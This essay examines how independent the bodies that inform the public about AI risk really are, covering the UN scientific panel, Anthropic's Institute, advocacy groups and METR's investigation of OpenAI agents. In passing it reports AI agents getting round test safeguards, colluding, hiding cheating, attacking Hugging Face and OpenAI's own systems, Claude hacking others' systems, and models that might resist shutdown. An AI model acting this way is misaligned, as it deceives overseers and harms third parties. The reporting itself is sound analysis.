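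The Secretary-General, António Guterres, ran an open call for candidates and drew up a list of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. The resolution barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. More than 2,600 people applied. Inquirer Plus reported that three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which handles the UN's digital technology policy.

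This time the United States insisted on a recorded vote. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel in principle but saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert Russia had nominated. The members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

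The US delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. Its representative told the Assembly that Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained of the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The objection about ceding authority is weak, since the panel has no authority over anyone. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because the Assembly received 40 names for 40 places and governments could not compare the people on the list with the 2,560 or more who were not. The panel nevertheless includes two Americans, both university professors.

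Governments had already argued over how much say they should have in the UN panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the negotiations in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence and largely got their way. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of the big technology companies.

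### Company employees on an independent panel

Despite that agreement, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, as Oweke points out. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, along with a managing director of Sberbank, a Russian bank that also builds AI models. Others hold government roles, including the Japanese member, Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs his government's expert committee on AI strategy.

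In its press release about the panel's first report, the United Nations (2026) described the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". This is plainly too strong for several of them. They do not represent their employers, and each has promised, as a UN expert on mission, not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. But employees can usually tell without instructions which conclusions would embarrass their company.

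A decent argument for including them is that the panel needs developers' expertise, as the UK AI Security Institute does, and that four people cannot outvote 36. But the UN panel seeks broad agreement, so a few reluctant members can influence the wording more than they would in a vote.

The UN could have obtained that expertise without giving company employees a seat. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested an expert committee closed to anyone with a current job, or substantial paid work, in industry or government. Companies would have given their views through a separate advisory council, and each working group could have included at most three experts with industry ties. But a council of 40 governments would have had to approve the annual report. The UN instead admitted company staff to the panel and gave governments no say over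 the text.

At an event in New York on 21 September 2026, a reporter asked about warnings from a former Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*). Bengio and Ressa, who has no post at a developer, said similar things, so there is no reason to think that Barral's job produced her opinion. But a sceptical citizen who hears a developer's executive play down fears about developers may well discount it anyway, which would hurt the panel's reputation as well as hers.

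### Who runs the secretariat, and who pays

Accounts differ on where the UN panel's secretariat is. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, and Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give the job to ODET. They wanted a working group of UN agencies to support the panel, partly because the agencies compete for mandates and money. But critics of the panel say the secretariat is inside ODET.

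The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) settles most of this dispute. ODET coordinates the secretariat, and the report lists ODET's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, as the coordinator. ODET staff handle fundraising, logistics and communications. Nine rapporteurs come from other parts of the UN, including UNESCO and the human rights office. Three people who help with drafting and editing answer to the panel on content and to United Nations University on administrative matters. The critics are therefore right that ODET is in charge, but it does not direct the people who help write the text.

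This is a useful protection, but it covers only one stage of the work. ODET also helped review the candidates for the panel, and it raises the money. It has its own policies to promote, and Gill praised the preliminary report in the press release that announced it. With so many roles, ODET can influence the panel without editing its text, for instance through the meetings it organises or the donors it approaches.

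The panel has no guaranteed budget. The resolution provides for support "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary contributions from governments, foundations, financial institutions and the private sector, so it does not bar AI developers from donating. The donors so far are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Spain also helped steer the resolution through the Assembly, and the panel held its first in-person meeting in Madrid, according to the United Nations.

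The resolution calls for "voluntary contributions that are made public in the interest of full transparency". The panel's secretariat published the donors' names but not how much each gave. This arguably falls short, because the resolution refers to the contributions themselves, and a reader who knows only that Japan gave something cannot judge whether the panel could manage without Japan's contribution.

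The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, well before the members' term ends. The panel's first comprehensive report is due the same year, and the members will write it knowing that the governments reading it may soon decide whether the panel continues.

### The preliminary report and its critics

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting and days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half. They concluded that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone could measure or govern them, that a few companies and countries controlled most development, and that nobody had a reliable way to control very autonomous systems. They also described benefits in health,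 science and farming.

A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They objected that readers had to take the panel's independence on trust, because the UN had not published individual members' declarations of interests, the amounts donors gave, the split between money and help in kind, or any conditions attached to either. They also asked who sets the panel's agenda, because its annual report has to appear in time for a meeting that governments schedule. They did not accuse the panel of having been captured, and said they did not doubt its members' integrity.

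They also had two objections to the content. The first was that the panel smoothed over disagreement. The UN describes the panel's job as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement, yet the members published a single account, with a disclaimer that there was "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning unanimous) and that nobody was expected to endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa had explained that with 40 scientists to satisfy, "you don't drift toward the most alarming claim", and called the result the minimum on which they all agreed. She meant this as reassurance, and it does make it unlikely that the report exaggerates. But the public learns little about the range of expert opinion from a minimum. If a quarter of the members thought a danger was much greater or much smaller than the report implies, readers would not be able to tell.

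The other objection was about evidence. The panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relied on what Tucker and colleagues call developer-produced and "developer-adjacent" evidence for its claims about capability. For example, Ressa told reporters that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The panel's reference for the test is Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. The estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months appears to draw on work by METR, a non-profit research organisation. METR is more independent than a developer but often needs developers' cooperation to see new models early.

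The panel could hardly have avoided such sources. Ressa said that only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and that everyone else gets what the companies choose to share. But the panel could have said who produced each important figure and whether outsiders had checked it. The UK institute's directors came close to doing this in their November letter.

The panel's critics disagree about its priorities. Tucker and colleagues think it gave too much prominence to the most advanced systems and to catastrophe, and too little to the everyday harms of AI already in use. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, thinks it is too keen on spreading AI around the world, which he expects to strengthen the companies whose power the panel worries about. He also argues that a "non-political" mandate is an illusion, since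 deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is itself political. He goes too far if he means that evidence can't constrain the answer, but he is right that selection matters. Tucker and colleagues propose a published method for choosing and ranking topics, which would address much of his concern.

### How other scientific bodies declare interests

The resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term. It does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it does not say what should happen if a member has a serious conflict. According to Oweke, these gaps exist because governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel's own chairs to write its rules. By contrast, a plenary of all member governments decides the conflict-of-interest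 rules for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

Tucker and colleagues compare three older systems for declaring interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declaration forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. IPCC authors make confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews. Citizens can check the European Medicines Agency's declarations themselves, but have to trust the committee's review of the IPCC's. For the AI panel, Tucker and colleagues recommend individual public declarations and a standing committee with the power to exclude members from particular topics, because publishing a conflict does not remove it.

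They must also decide what counts as a conflict of interest. The IPCC (2024) defines one narrowly, as a situation in which a person could gain directly and materially from the outcome of an IPCC report. Strong opinions don't count, and the IPCC tries to balance them when it chooses its authors. The definition also covers only current interests. Applied to AI, it would probably catch a researcher who holds shares in a developer but miss one who left the developer last month or hopes to join it next year. That is a large gap, because people in AI often move between companies, institutes and government. The rules could partly close it by requiring members to disclose their employment over the past few years and any job offers.

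Rules for members would not cover everyone who affects the text, either. A draft policy for another science panel, prepared through the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), also covers authors, review editors and professional staff from outside the UN. A similar rule could cover the AI panel's drafting assistants and the outside experts it consults.

Tucker and colleagues disclosed at the end of their article that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that their laboratory receives money from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. The editor added that the website, Tech Policy Press, had received funding from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's donors. These disclosures help readers weigh the criticism. They also strengthen it, because the site published a complaint about Omidyar money despite having received some. The panel could publish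 similar disclosures for its 40 members in a few pages.

### After the criticism

A search in late 2026 found no reply from the panel to Tucker and colleagues, and no published declarations of members' interests. The co-chairs explained their methods at the launch briefing, before the critique appeared.

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts after Byline Times, a British news site, found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These conflicts do not show that anyone altered a finding. But the public learned about them from a journalist 12 weeks after the report came out, when a register could have disclosed them on the first day. This makes the UN look as though it was hiding something, even if it was not.

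Four days earlier the panel had given better evidence of its independence by publishing its first thematic brief, on OpenAI's agents and their attack on the platform Hugging Face. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the members found that agents had got round the safeguards on their tests, coordinated with one another and concealed attempts to cheat. They wrote that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". Bengio said that the incident raised serious questions about how developers train AI agents. The brief criticised a named developer's conduct, and it came out about two months after the attack, early enough to help people decide what to do about AI agents.

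The brief also shows that the panel can publish on its own initiative. Governments set the calendar for its annual report, but the resolution lets it issue briefs "as it deems necessary", and nobody outside the panel has to approve them. Few bodies that report on AI have this right in writing. The panel's weakness is its access to information, because its mandate is to summarise existing research and it must rely on whatever the developer and outside investigators have released. Oweke adds that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, which is a reasonable trade-off for speed if the panel corrects its mistakes in public.

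### What line-by-line approval buys and costs

Scientists write the IPCC's long assessments of climate science, and governments then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Oweke notes that governments also help define the questions and review the drafts, while the scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence and drafting the reports. In the AI panels, governments have no vote on any of the text.

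Approval gives governments a stake in the findings. A government that has accepted a sentence in the summary finds it harder to dismiss that sentence later, and its officials have had to understand the text to argue about it. When oil exporters and low-lying islands have both agreed to a statement about warming, a citizen also has good reason to think it isn't partisan. In Cash and colleagues' terms, approval adds legitimacy, which the IPCC was short of in its early years.

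Approval slows publication. Oweke puts an IPCC assessment cycle at six to seven years, although drafting and scientific review take up most of that. He also says that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Under a similar procedure, the AI panel could not have published a brief by late September about an attack in July. Approval can also weaken the wording, since Morse and colleagues describe the IPCC as working by consensus, which allows a determined minority to hold out for weaker language. Most people who read anything from the IPCC read the summary or news reports based on it, so whoever controls the summary controls most of what the public hears. Tucker and colleagues regard this control as the climate panel's most serious independence problem, ahead of funding.

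At the July launch, an Agence France-Presse reporter raised a different worry with Bengio. She said that thirty years ago the IPCC had mostly described the science and it had not worked, so an AI panel that makes no recommendations might be limited in the same way. Bengio replied that mixing evidence with preferences distorts the evidence, and gave the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary as an example. People who had seen it had advised the UN to separate science from policy, and to leave policy to the Global Dialogue. His answer explains why the panel keeps recommendations out of its findings, but this approach relies on governments to act on the findings on their own initiative, and the panel is too new for anyone to know whether they will.

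Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a council of 40 governments could change the text only by a two-thirds majority, and any government could add a footnote recording its dissent. The amending power looks dangerous because 27 governments could rewrite a finding about, say, state surveillance. The footnote is a better idea. It would let a government object publicly without changing the text, and citizens would learn both what the scientists found and which governments reject it. It would suit a public-information body particularly well, provided the scientists did not have to delay publication for the footnotes.

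Probably none of this would have won over the United States, which denied that the UN had any competence in the field.

### One scientist at the head of both

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Ressa. UN panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are also senior advisers to the Safety Report, and fellow member Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel. Mila, which supplies part of the Safety Report's secretariat, says several of its people also contributed to the UN report.

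On a favourable reading, it is sensible for Bengio to sit on both bodies. Few scientists have his standing, and his presence on both helps to stop them duplicating each other's work or publishing contradictory accounts from which governments could choose the more convenient. As chair he has ultimate responsibility for the Safety Report, but he has less power at the UN, where he is one of 40 members who must broadly agree and shares the chair with a journalist whose main concern is the spread of lies online. He has not used either position to claim certainty. At the July launch he said he did not know whether progress in AI would hit a wall the following month or accelerate sharply.

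On the other reading, one person has too much influence over what the world's governments hear about AI. Bengio has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and he is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI, whose work matters more if he is right. Under the IPCC's rules, his opinion would count as a bias to balance rather than a conflict of interest, and balance is harder when the same person leads both panels. Tucker and colleagues observed, without naming anyone, that the UN report's emphasis on catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members.

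The overlap does most harm when readers treat the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. The UN panel cites the Safety Report for its claim that AI capabilities are still improving. Both reports also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need proof before they act but may get it too late. Someone who read the Safety Report in February and the UN report in July would reasonably conclude that a second group of experts had independently reached the same answer, but the second group relied partly on the first, and the same scientist chaired both. With a different chair, the next Safety Report would lose some prestige but be more independent of the UN panel.

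## Information about AI risk published or paid for by developers

The two expert panels depend on evidence published by others, and much of it comes from developers. Developers also have a more direct influence on what the public hears about AI risk. Anthropic has set up an institute to inform the public and has given money to a group that campaigns for regulation. OpenAI's president has helped fund the opposing campaign. OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face and publish a report. The same questions about money, appointments, publication and sources of information apply to all of these efforts.

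### A research institute inside Anthropic

Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 to "tell the world what we're learning" about the problems powerful AI will bring. It combined three of the company's research teams. The Frontier Red Team looks for the limits of what AI systems can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks their effect on jobs and the economy. The Institute had about 30 staff, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its Head of Public Benefit, leads it.

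The argument for the Institute is that some evidence exists only inside developers. Nobody else can measure how much of a developer's research its AI systems do, or see how its agents behave on its internal computers. Even the UK AI Security Institute, which has unusually good access, relied partly on Anthropic's own figures when its directors wrote to the Prime Minister in November. The public would probably know less if Anthropic employed nobody to publish such information.

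The argument against relying on the Institute's work is that the company holding the evidence also decides how much of it to release. Readers cannot tell whether a subject is missing because the researchers found nothing or because someone decided not to publish what they found.

Anthropic pays for the Institute. The Decoder reported that Clark said he had "no concerns" about research funding, although the company was then suing 17 federal agencies over its classification as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic can probably afford 30 researchers, but it could shrink or close the Institute after an awkward finding without outside approval.

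Anthropic also chose the Institute's head, who has a lot to lose if the company does badly because he is a founder and an executive. Some of his staff may be freer. Anton Korinek, who leads a project on how AI could change the economy, is on leave from a professorship at the University of Virginia. He could go back to that job if he resigned over a suppressed paper, but this protects only him, and only until his leave ends.

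Anthropic promised that the Institute would report "candidly". The launch announcement does not give the Institute a right to publish over management's objections, or require it to disclose when it has withheld something. A search in late 2026 found no such protection elsewhere. The web page of *Societal Impacts*, one of the merged teams, makes the broader promise "We publish what we learn", but the company could remove that sentence at any time. The team also releases a dataset, which is more useful than the promise because outside researchers can draw their own conclusions from it, although Anthropic selects what it contains.

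A dispute at OpenAI shows what can go wrong without written protection. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reported accusations that the company had censored its own economic research to play down the harm AI might do. At least two employees left, including the economist Tom Cunningham. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right because they haven't seen the research. Anthropic's economists have not publicly made such a complaint, but if they had one, they would be in much the same position.

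### Has the Institute published anything costly?

An organisation best shows its independence by publishing something its funder would have preferred to keep quiet. The Institute's most revealing publication so far is probably Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026. It covers how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The UK institute's directors used Anthropic's figure that Claude did most of the work on 26 per cent of research tasks.

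It is hard to say whether publishing that figure harmed Anthropic. The figure will alarm citizens who worry about losing control of AI, but it may please investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post about the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, describes its core business plan as getting AI to improve itself. If he is right, the 26 per cent figure is also evidence that the plan is working. The measure of oversight is a better test of whether Anthropic will publish unfavourable information, because investors gain nothing from hearing that a company can't keep track of its agents. If Anthropic keeps publishing that measure, readers will notice if it gets worse or is later dropped.

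Anthropic has made decisions that clearly lost it money or goodwill. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relates an exchange between the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin, in which Amodei's examples included delaying the Mythos model, supporting export controls and filtering biological information aggressively. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions hurt the company, though he thinks outside circumstances forced some of them. They are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue, but most have little to do with publishing unwelcome findings. Amodei also mentioned Anthropic's long reports on its models, which do bear on publication, but the company writes them itself.

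One of Calvin's examples is more relevant to a public-information body. After incidents in which Claude hacked into other people's systems, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the best explanation was a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this reassuring explanation. The Institute employs people who could have assessed the explanation publicly, but a search found no sign that they did. An institute with a real right to publish might have said within days that the evidence didn't support Anthropic's explanation.

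Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in the group's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that from its first safety policy Anthropic concentrated too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from today's chatbots, such as ordinary errors. She was discussing the company, not Anthropic's institute, whose work on jobs and on how people use Claude partly answers her. But Anthropic still decides which harms its researchers study, just as a British minister decided that the AI Security Institute would no longer study bias.

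### Anthropic's outside checks

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is also supposed to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic (2026) calls the Trust independent when announcing the appointment of a former California Supreme Court judge as a trustee. The Trust wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress. Daniela Amodei, another founder, writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Printing the trustees' comments is a reasonable response to that problem, but Mowshowitz reads the share filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Anthropic could still give the trustees a narrower task, such as settling disputes between the Institute and management over what to publish, but this would reassure people only if the trustees announced their decisions.

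The share filing may be a more reliable source on some risks than anything Anthropic publishes voluntarily. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* found that risks took up nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages. In the filing, Anthropic warns that its models could resist being shut down, and that AI systems which build their successors could pass on hard-to-detect faults. Unlike citizens who read the Institute's reports, investors can sue a company that conceals a serious risk from them, so its lawyers have a strong reason to mention anything that might go wrong.

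Securities filings are limited as public information because they list what could happen but rarely how likely it is. Readers disagree about how frank this filing is. CBS News emphasised its reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", whereas Mowshowitz thought the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a document of that length can mention a danger without dwelling on it.

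Clark acknowledged the underlying difficulty in NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026), saying, "We don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying." He also said that Anthropic had slowed down several times, but not what it had slowed, when, or for how long. An executive can leave out these details, but Clark also heads a public-information body, and the head of such a body ought to supply them.

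### Political groups and public education

Gambling and tobacco companies, among others, have paid for public education about their own products. In American AI politics, the same groups do both public education and campaigning. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited money on elections but must name its donors. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna.

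Leading the Future created an offshoot, Build American AI, to run advertisements about issues rather than candidates. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the group wanted federal rules for AI instead of state ones, and that as a non-profit it did not have to disclose its donors. By August 2026 it had about $50 million. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* lists paid advertising, research and "public education" among the planned uses of the money, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The campaign promotes building more data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Build American AI was also starting its own super PAC to support candidates who agree with it and oppose those who don't.

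Almost none of the group's money has a known source. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*, official records showed that the super PAC Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, 1 per cent of the cash the group reported the following August. Leading the Future may have given more since. It is not known whether any AI company has given directly, so viewers of the advertisements cannot tell whose interests they serve.

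Transformer also examined how Build American AI came to claim more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. By early March the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000, roughly a dollar a name, on advertisements asking people to help America "beat China" by leaving their contact details. The people are mostly real, but filling in a form is weak evidence of conviction, and some may have misunderstood what they were joining. One advertisement urged Congress to "act now", which suggested the group wanted strict regulation soon. Apart from the privacy policy, the only reference to regulation that Transformer found on the group's website was a template letter about removing unnecessary rules. Build American AI did not answer Transformer's questions.

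Build American AI can publish whatever it likes, whenever it likes, but this is very weak evidence of independence because its purpose is to promote a view its funders already hold. A publication right protects organisations that might reach conclusions their funders dislike, so it does little for an advocacy group, whose conclusions are settled in advance.

Public First Action, which campaigns for stronger rules, does not do much better on the same questions. It has raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, and has links to three super PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had not donated again. Transformer noted that Anthropic was the only publicly named donor, but that the group described its work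 as a fight against "Big Tech". If it has named nobody since, about three-quarters of its money comes from unknown donors.

The known donor's interest is less obvious here than with Build American AI. A company that funds people who want to regulate it may sincerely think regulation is necessary. It may also expect to cope with the rules better than its competitors, or hope to influence what they contain. Anthropic has sent Congress a draft bill that would override much state AI law, according to Mowshowitz, who thought parts of it were weaker than the existing proposal. Public First Action could show some independence by criticising the draft wherever it falls short of the safeguards the group wants.

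Citizens who hear from both groups will learn something, because each has a motive to expose the other's weakest claims. But they may not get a balanced account, because neither group has much reason to question the belief that AI is extremely powerful. Developers and their investors gain from that belief whether they call AI a national asset or a danger.

### Charities and their donors

Some charities that warn about AI never support a political candidate, and their research can be careful. Many of them depend on a few philanthropists who already regard advanced AI as a serious danger. These donors may have chosen a charity because it agreed with them, and the charity may hire people who share that outlook, so the donors need not threaten to withhold a grant.

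Money made from AI companies can also create conflicts of interest for the bodies it funds. Amodei's list of costly decisions included a recent contribution of 5 per cent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. If this means 5 per cent of the whole company, and Anthropic is worth the $1 trillion or more that CBS News expects, the fund would hold about $50 billion. That could pay for a great deal of useful work, including work on AI safety. But staff at a charity that relied on grants from the fund would know that a damaging report about Anthropic might lower the company's share price and, with it, the charity's income. The fund could avoid most of this problem by selling its shares soon and making grants that last for many years.

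Charities also need to disclose who funds them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, probably damaged its reputation more by keeping OpenAI's funding secret than it would have by taking the money openly. OpenAI supported FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, under a contract that barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time OpenAI launched its o3 model. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI would have access to them. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu later wrote that it should have made openness with the mathematicians "a non-negotiable part" of the deal, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

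### An outside investigation of OpenAI

The non-profit METR obtained better terms when it investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, OpenAI allowed two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to work at its premises for six days in total.

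METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse some 1,300 records of what the agents had done and thought, most of them extremely long. It disclosed the gift and put its value at about $400,000. A one-off gift of computing time gives a company less influence than a grant that it might renew, so funding was probably the smallest threat to METR's independence.

METR's agreement with OpenAI limited what it could investigate. On 29 July the two agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had proposed in an earlier blog post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test its agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had wanted such investigations to focus on which "motives"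 lay behind an AI system's misbehaviour and how they had arisen from its training and use. The agreement allowed METR to examine the agents' reasoning but not how training had produced it. It also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

Within those limits, OpenAI gave METR more access than it had first planned. It had scheduled a two-day visit but invited the team back twice after they raised problems with the data, and the number of agents' records they could read grew from about 285 to about 1,300. The last visit followed a draft in which METR said its evidence was incomplete. OpenAI evidently preferred sharing more records to letting that limitation stand, so an evaluator's right to describe what it has not seen can help it get more access.

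### Who could change the text

OpenAI agreed from the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. This covered nearly everything the investigators found, because investigators inside a company learn almost nothing that is already public. METR kept one safeguard: it would state on the first page whether OpenAI had cut anything important without the report acknowledging it. In the published report, METR stated that OpenAI had not.

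The cuts METR acknowledged included some figures and part of the background on how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. A company's power to remove material can also delay publication, because the two sides must first agree on the cuts. In this case they agreed quickly, and METR's report came out ten days after its last visit ended on 16 August, on the same day as OpenAI's own.

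OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, the investigators say they were "consciously aware" that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgements in drafting, editing and agreeing the cuts. They add that they stand by their conclusions. METR needs good relations with developers to do its work, and the footnote is evidence that this need can influence a report even when the developer makes no threats.

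The investigators also disclosed the limits of their work. They could not question the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. They could request data from the company but had no direct access to its systems. They did not have the agents' transcripts from a later episode, between 13 and 19 July, when agents compromised OpenAI's own systems, because the agreement excluded it. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5 per cent, to read the material. These assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and METR could not rule out that the assistants had misled it.

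### Whether to call it independent

On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody in another industry would call the report independent, because OpenAI could cut the text and could refuse METR access next time. The commenter praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry on such restrictive terms, and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. Others thought the report was limited but much better than hearing only from OpenAI.

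On the definitions used here, METR had some formal independence, since it took no fee and had a guaranteed right to describe the terms. It had no publication right, and its actual independence was partial by its own account. But the public still learned things from the investigation that it would not otherwise have known. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's own report omitted the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. METR at least summarised them. After reading the agents' reasoning itself, METR also disputed the usual press explanation of why they had attacked Hugging Face.

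The public may not have noticed who wrote each report. A later newsletter, Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), described both as published by OpenAI before explaining that METR and Redwood had written one of them. Simultaneous publication makes that confusion more likely. If METR had published a week later on its own site, readers could have compared its account with OpenAI's and seen more easily that it was separate work.

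Hugging Face, the victim, did not need OpenAI's permission to publish its own technical account. It did so on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI, with more code and evidence from its systems, according to Forlini. It also asked OpenAI for the agents' records. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* pointed out that OpenAI would have to remove passwords and details of exploitable flaws before any public release, but researchers could study the agents' behaviour without them. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to the request at the time. Releasing the records would have let people with no relationship with OpenAI to protect check METR's conclusions.

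Anthropic has since promised a more permanent arrangement. Its September post on measuring AI development says it will place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the Institute's measurements. This would supply much of the outside checking that Clark told NPR was missing. The organisations may contradict one another in public, which would be informative, but the company could also drop a troublesome one without losing the whole scheme. An evaluator who can read everything but needs permission to publish would have the same problem as METR, for longer. Anthropic could address this with contracts that limit its cuts to security details and genuine trade secrets, and that let evaluators publish after a fixed number of days even if the company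 has not finished its comments.

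## A nuclear expert institute merged into the regulator: France

METR's investigators worked inside OpenAI and could publish only what OpenAI allowed. For more than twenty years, France's main experts on nuclear safety had much more freedom. Their institute, the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), was separate from both the nuclear companies and the regulator, and it often published its opinion of a reactor while the regulator was still deciding what to do. On 1 January 2025, France merged most of the institute into the regulator. The merger tests whether the public can still find out what experts think of a risk when those experts work for the authority that rules on it.

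### What France built after Chernobyl

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the French depended almost entirely on one small government office, the SCPRI, for news of the fallout. The SCPRI collected the country's radioactivity measurements, and its director, Pierre Pellerin, told the public that levels had risen but posed no danger to health. On 6 May the agriculture ministry announced that distance had spared France completely. This was false, since rain had already brought radioactive caesium down over Corsica and parts of the east. Many people still recall officials saying that the cloud had stopped at the border, though nobody seems to have said exactly that, and Pellerin won defamation cases over it. That same year, a biology teacher, Michèle Rivasi, and others founded their own laboratory, CRIIRAD, because they no longer believed the state's figures.

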